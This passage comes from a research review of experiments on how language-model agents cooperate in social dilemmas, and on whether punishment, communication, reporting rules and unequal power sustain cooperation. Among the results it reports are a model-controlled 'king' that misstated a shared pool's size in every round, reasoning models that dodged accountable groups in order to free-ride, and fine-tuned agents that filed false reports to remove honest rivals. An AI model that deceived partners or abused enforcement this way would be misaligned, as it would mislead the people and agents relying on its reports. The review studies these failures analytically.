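Affonso's results don't show the same drop in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%), the opposite of what Li and Shirado found.

Differences between the games can explain much of the disagreement. Careful thought leads a selfish player to defect in a one-shot dilemma but not necessarily in a repeated one, so reasoning could reduce cooperation in one-shot games but not in repeated ones, even if the model's values stay the same. *SODE* (2026) complicates this explanation because its reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains even where that undermined stable cooperation. Wording that emphasised a long horizon led them to return favours again.

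The first half of the human hypothesis, spontaneous giving, also fits newer models poorly. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. Most of the models had to write out their reasoning, even if they had no special reasoning mode. The clearest test of spontaneous giving is therefore Gemini 3 Flash, which also defected when its reasoning was switched off and it was told to answer without explanation. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

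But the instruction to maximise points may have already removed the generosity, leaving none for reasoning to reduce. Li and Shirado's hypothesis needs a test on current models that varies both the instruction and the amount of reasoning. If fast answers are generous only when the prompt states no goal, the generosity may come from the model inferring what the user wants rather than from intuition.

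Models that answer without explicit reasoning do not always cooperate steadily. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three of four such models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however much of the game they could remember. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round but 25% when it saw eighty.

### Partners that think alike

Reasoning can also lead a self-interested model to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

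Suppose the similarity score is the probability p that the partner makes the same choice. With the usual payoffs (3 or 1 each for matching choices, 5 and 0 otherwise), an agent would calculate:

expected points from cooperating = 3p

expected points from defecting = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which the agent's choice is evidence of what its partner will do. Under causal decision theory, the argument fails because choosing to cooperate doesn't make the partner cooperate.

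Six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, completing the switch between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, which neither theory explains. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level. Each figure comes from only ten answers, but the six models' change between 0% and 100% is too large to be chance.

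The reasoning before these choices was mostly about the model's own payoff and hardly at all about the group's. So two agents with the same selfish goal can differ completely in how much they cooperate, because one treats a partner's similarity as a reason to cooperate and the other doesn't. This difference could matter in practice, since many deployed agents run on the same few models. Agents may also be too easily persuaded that a partner is similar. In some of Kundu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random numbers.

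### Training a model to be selfish or moral

If a model's training shapes how it cooperates, a developer might be able to choose the result. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried this with GPT-4o. They trained one version to be purely selfish and another to give equal weight to self-interest and to a principle associated with Kant, that people should act as they would want everyone to act. The two versions were meant to maximise these values:

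selfish value = expected own payoff, given how others are likely to play

moral value = (1 − κ) × selfish value + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The weight κ was 0.5. All training examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player chooses first and the other sees that choice before responding. Each player is equally likely to go first.

Suppose mutual cooperation pays 65 points each and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Lu and colleagues assumed that other players cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in response to cooperation and 11% in response to defection. A player who always defects can then expect 39.3 points, and one who cooperates when moving first and copies the other player when moving second can expect 31.8, so the selfish agent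 should defect. If both players used the same strategy, each would get 25 by defecting and 65 by cooperating. The moral value of a strategy is the average of this payoff and the expected one, which is 32.2 for defecting and 48.4 for cooperating.

Each version learned from 400 such problems with worked solutions. Lu and colleagues then tested both versions in the same game and in two others not used in training. In their trust game, an investor decides whether to hand money to a recipient. Any money handed over grows, and the recipient decides whether to share it or keep it. In their ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between an equal and an unequal split.

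| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Shares the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

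The training clearly changed how the selfish version responded to cooperation, whereas describing the agent as selfish or moral in the prompt had not produced stable differences of this kind. But the selfish version still cooperated every time it moved first, even when its own stated expectations implied that it would earn more by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many problems in which cooperating first is the best move.

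The new behaviour carried over unevenly to the other games. The selfish version shared 55% of the time as the recipient in the trust game, where a selfish player should never share. Both versions also rejected about half of the unequal splits. Neither value function recommends this, because rejecting left them with 10 points and even the worst offer was worth 15. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before answering, behaved much more like the selfish ideal without this training.

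Lu and colleagues also asked the versions whether they would buy a self-driving car that saves as many lives as possible, even at its passengers' expense. The selfish version's willingness fell from 87.5% when the other passenger was a co-worker to 20% when it was a relative. The moral version's willingness stayed at about 66%. Untrained GPT-4o gave similar answers (71% and 66%), so the training may have contributed little to the moral version's impartiality. On standard safety tests, the trained models showed less bias and were better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

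The last application was a simulated market with two sellers, each run by a copy of the same model version. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
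| Undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The moral version charged customers the least under both prompts. Lu and colleagues consider its low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula they trained it on implies higher prices. If both sellers charged the same price, each would earn the most at 1.93, so a seller that gave weight to what would happen if the other did the same should charge more than a selfish one. The formula doesn't include customers. The training did affect pricing, but the model apparently learned something other than the rule its developers wrote.

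## Punishment, communication and other institutions

An institution is a set of rules that changes what players can do, know or expect. A fishing village creates one when it lets members fine each other, posts every boat's catch on a board or holds a meeting before the season. Any of these could prevent overfishing even if the villagers care no more about each other than before.

In the public goods game described earlier, where four players hold 20 points each, a player always ends up 12 points better off by keeping everything than by contributing everything. In a version with punishment, players can see each other's contributions and spend 1 point to take 3 away from someone. If the other three spend a total of 5 points to punish a free-rider, the free-rider loses 15, so a purely selfish player who expects this will contribute everything.

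But punishing others uses up a player's own resources, so a selfish player would rather leave it to someone else. This second-order dilemma is behind a wider disagreement. Some people conclude that good rules matter more than good dispositions, since rules can make even selfish players cooperate. Others reply that rules work only if members are willing to join, report honestly and punish the right people.

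### Punishment among people

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) cites several studies from the United States and Western Europe, including an experiment Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, in which punishment always raised contributions in public goods games. To see whether this held elsewhere, the researchers had 1,120 students in sixteen cities play the game described above in fixed groups, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Nobody learned who had punished them. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in eight of the cities.

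| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions rose in eleven of the sixteen cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and did not change significantly in the other five. Students punished free-riders to a fairly similar degree everywhere. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Average contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90).

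Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Punished free-riders couldn't see who had punished them but could guess that it was a high contributor, and students who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Some of it may have been well meant, because a student who contributed 5 points and punished someone who contributed 6 may have wanted both of them to contribute more.

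Antisocial punishment can't explain the whole gap between cities. Students in the cities where it later became common already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished, so they probably arrived with different expectations. But introducing the same punishment rule in every city also widened the gap between the highest and lowest average contributions, from 6.6 points to 12.3.

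Even when punishment raises contributions, it can leave a group poorer, since both the punisher and the punished lose money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* with 7,100 online participants, varying 14 features of the game at once. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what the group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In a second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and that drop could be due to chance.

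The effect of punishment on earnings depended heavily on the game. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. Each of these extremes comes from only 8 to 12 repetitions, so they probably overstate the true range, but the variation across games was larger than chance would explain.

### Talking and choosing the rules

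Whether players could chat was the best predictor of how well a group did with punishment. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled this variable, their statistical model's prediction error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. Chatting likely helps because it lets a group agree on how much to give and who deserves punishment. The damage a punishment did relative to its price had almost no effect on the predictions.

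In those games, people contributed to a pool instead of harvesting from one. The best-known evidence on harvesting comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can sustain shared resources through rules they make and monitor themselves. In her laboratory experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner, people also harvested less when they could talk and choose their own penalties. Her field cases are weaker evidence that the rules themselves preserve resources, because communities whose members already trust each other may find it easier to agree on rules. Language-model agents in GovSim also preserved their lake better when they could talk.

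People sometimes choose to join groups that allow punishment. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, players could move each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds about 93% had joined the group that allowed them, where contributions were close to the maximum.

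### Models that can avoid sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated that experiment with language models from 2024 and early 2025. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked a group and contributed up to 20 tokens, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided among that group's members. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend tokens from a separate allowance. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build lasting reputations.

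| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices to stay outside the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 2% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 57% | 7% |
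| o1-preview | 9.2 | 52% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 72% | 69% |

The four models without special reasoning training never free-rode. Of the five reasoning versions, o1-mini often did, as did o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning, though those two had only one run each. This fits Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning reduces giving. But o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference.

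For the three models that free-rode most, the last two columns of the table are almost identical. Most likely, these models contributed when others could punish them and kept their tokens when nobody could. One o1-mini agent gave this reason, writing that it would earn the most by contributing nothing because the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation. If so, the sanctions worked on these agents, and the weakness was that joining the group with sanctions was voluntary.

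GPT-4o mini shows the opposite pattern. It stayed outside the group with sanctions 41% of the time but always gave more than 5 tokens, so it probably didn't need the threat of punishment.

The cooperative models also enforced their norms differently from people. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while GPT-4o's agents gave almost only rewards. A reward moves a token from one agent to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But GPT-4o's agents never met a free-rider in these games, so we can't tell whether they would have punished one.

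### One agent with more power

Institutions can also give some members more power than others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested this with eleven models in a game adapted from an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30 in steps of $3. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of the amount left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore gains the agent 25 cents in that round and costs each of the others 75 cents.

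In the equal version, all four agents choose at once. In the boss version, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last but can take everything left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others, who can't check it. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs each, for the six models Borah studied most closely.

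| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ignorance of what harvest was sustainable doesn't explain most of the collapses. In a separate quiz, GPT-4o mini picked a sustainable harvest every time, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round. The word "king" doesn't seem to have caused the overharvesting either. When Borah replaced the role names with neutral labels such as "Agent D", GPT-4o mini's pool still collapsed and GPT-4o's still lasted.

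GPT-4o's restraint may have been strategic. In the runs that Borah plots, its king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. A selfish king who plans ahead would do the same, because whatever stays in the pool doubles. When the king controlled the announcement, GPT-4o misstated the size of the pool in all 40 rounds it played.

The five runs of each model also provide little more information than a single run would, because Borah set the models to choose their most likely answer. Llama 3.3 70B's king runs, for example, all ended after two rounds with the same total payoff.

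In the original experiment, with 280 people, giving one player a king's power also undermined cooperation. Borah reports that GPT-4o's kings were the most human-like, taking $17.40 in the first round compared with $18.16 for people. But the human figures need checking. By those figures, three human peasants left $13.41 in the pool, which is impossible because the pool holds $120 and each peasant can take at most $30, so they must leave at least $30. The $13.41 is presumably what each peasant left of a $30 share. If the kings' figure is also relative to such a share, human kings may have taken far more than $18.

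### Reports and removals

Online platforms often rely on users to report each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this kind of reporting among competing AI agents in simulations of social media marketing, chatbots competing for customers, and a shared fishery. Agents had to follow rules, such as making no deceptive product claims, and could report rivals that broke them.

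Half of the agents were prone to misbehave. In one set of simulations, the researchers made these agents by fine-tuning an open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In the others, they told the model to win at all costs, and in some cases they also hinted that it should misuse reports or openly ordered it to.

Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target for good. The fine-tuned agents used this rule to remove honest rivals, although nobody had trained or told them to. On social media and in the chatbot market, well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. The effect resembles antisocial punishment, but the motive seems to be competitive advantage, not revenge.

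In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Removing any competitor helps a marketing agent win votes, but a fishing agent gains most by removing whoever is overfishing. The reporting rule was the same in both settings, so the difference in accuracy probably came from what agents could gain by filing false reports.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five rules. The table covers the fine-tuned agents. A score of 1 means a rule removed agents no more accurately than chance, and higher scores are better.

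| What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same check, and false reporters are out | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

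Removing false reporters backfired in the chatbot market because well-behaved agents sometimes made mistakes too. The last rule is more forgiving of a single error. With a penalty weight of 3, it scores a reporter as follows:

reputation = (2 + confirmed reports) ÷ (3 + confirmed reports + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. One false report cuts its reputation to 1/3, and a second cuts it to 1/6. Returning to 2/3 takes 6 confirmed reports after one false report and 18 after two, so an agent can't make up for lying with just a few honest reports.

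This rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of misbehaviour. Removing false reporters worked best when the researchers had openly told agents to abuse the system, so the best rule depends partly on who the members are. The ranking might also change if far fewer than half of the agents misbehaved.

### Unequal treatment

Rules can weaken cooperation if they treat members unequally, according to *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), gives more detail. The researchers created 104 agents with different personal profiles and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to help, donate, volunteer and so on. When only some agents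 received recognition or benefits for helping, the ratings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell by 25% to 32%. Unequal burdens lowered them by 19% to 23%.

The effect also spread among agents when the researchers gave a fifth of the GPT-4o agents unequal burdens and let agents see some of their neighbours' choices over 30 rounds. By the tenth round, most agents rated their situation as unfair, and even those the policy didn't directly affect had become less willing to help.

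This is weak evidence about behaviour. An agent gives up nothing by stating a lower number on a scale, and asking agents in every round how unfair their treatment was may have revealed what the experiment was about. This part also had no human comparison.

The same study's test of punishment by bystanders is more informative because punishing cost the bystander money. The bystander watched one player divide $30 with another, and could either accept the split and collect $10 or give up some of that $10 to wipe out the divider's earnings. The researchers compared five older models with 54 people.

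People punished less as splits became fairer or punishment became more expensive. OpenAI's GPT models behaved similarly, though they punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal splits at almost any price, and Qwen2.5-7B rarely punished. A rule that relied on bystanders to punish would therefore give a group of Qwen agents little protection, while DeepSeek agents might spend more on enforcement than it was worth. Henrich and colleagues found that bystander punishment varies widely, so the 54 people in this comparison, who were recruited online, can't represent people in general.

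### Groups of hundreds

Cooperative agents can disappear from a population even if none of them changes its behaviour, because users may stop choosing them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to be either collective or selfish, then had it write a strategy in words and turn that strategy into a program. This made large groups practical to simulate, since a program can play thousands of games without calling the model again.

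In the simulation, 512 users each picked a model and one of the two attitudes. After every few games, each user compared results with a random other user and might copy that user's choice. The pressure to copy better results was mild, since a user with the worst possible result copied one with the best possible result 73% of the time, compared with half the time when their results were equal. The table shows the populations after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

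| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a shared loss | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups help sustain cooperation partly because a group of four will sometimes, by chance, consist entirely of collective agents, which almost never happens in a group of 64. These all-collective groups do so well that other users copy them.

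But agents in the larger groups also had less incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, the experimenters doubled contributions and divided them equally, so a contributor got back 50% of its contribution in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. The collapse therefore can't be attributed to group size alone. An experiment that kept the individual return constant would show how much size matters by itself.

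The results show how users' choices can reward selfishness, but not how cooperative these models are by default, because the researchers told the agents which attitude to adopt. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments need institutions such as reputations or communication channels, but they didn't test any.

### Do rules matter more than dispositions?

The best evidence for rules comes from experiments that change the rules and keep the players the same, as Alsobay and colleagues did with people and Borah did with models. Rules are also more practical, because whoever runs a marketplace can change its rules but can't retrain other companies' agents. Willis and colleagues' simulations suggest that agents' good dispositions may not survive anyway if users keep switching to whatever earns more.

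The evidence for dispositions comes from experiments that keep the rules the same and change the players. The clearest case is Herrmann and colleagues' experiment in sixteen cities. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that some models avoid the group that could hold them accountable, and Ye and Steinhardt found that some use a reporting system against honest rivals.

In Borah's results, six models played under the same four sets of rules, so the effects of rules and models can be roughly compared. The rules account for about 46% of the variation in how often the pool survived, the models for about 33%, and particular pairings of the two for the rest. These shares would change with other rules or models, but they suggest that both factors matter.

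The argument that institutions need good members is stronger against rules that members have to enforce than against a limit that the system imposes automatically. A boss and a king both move last and see what the others took, but a boss can't take more than $30. Across the six models, the pool survived in 47% of runs with a boss and 23% with a king, and the limit didn't require any agent to report or punish anyone. Someone still has to set the limit, and a platform owner who can change it at will is more like the king than the boss.
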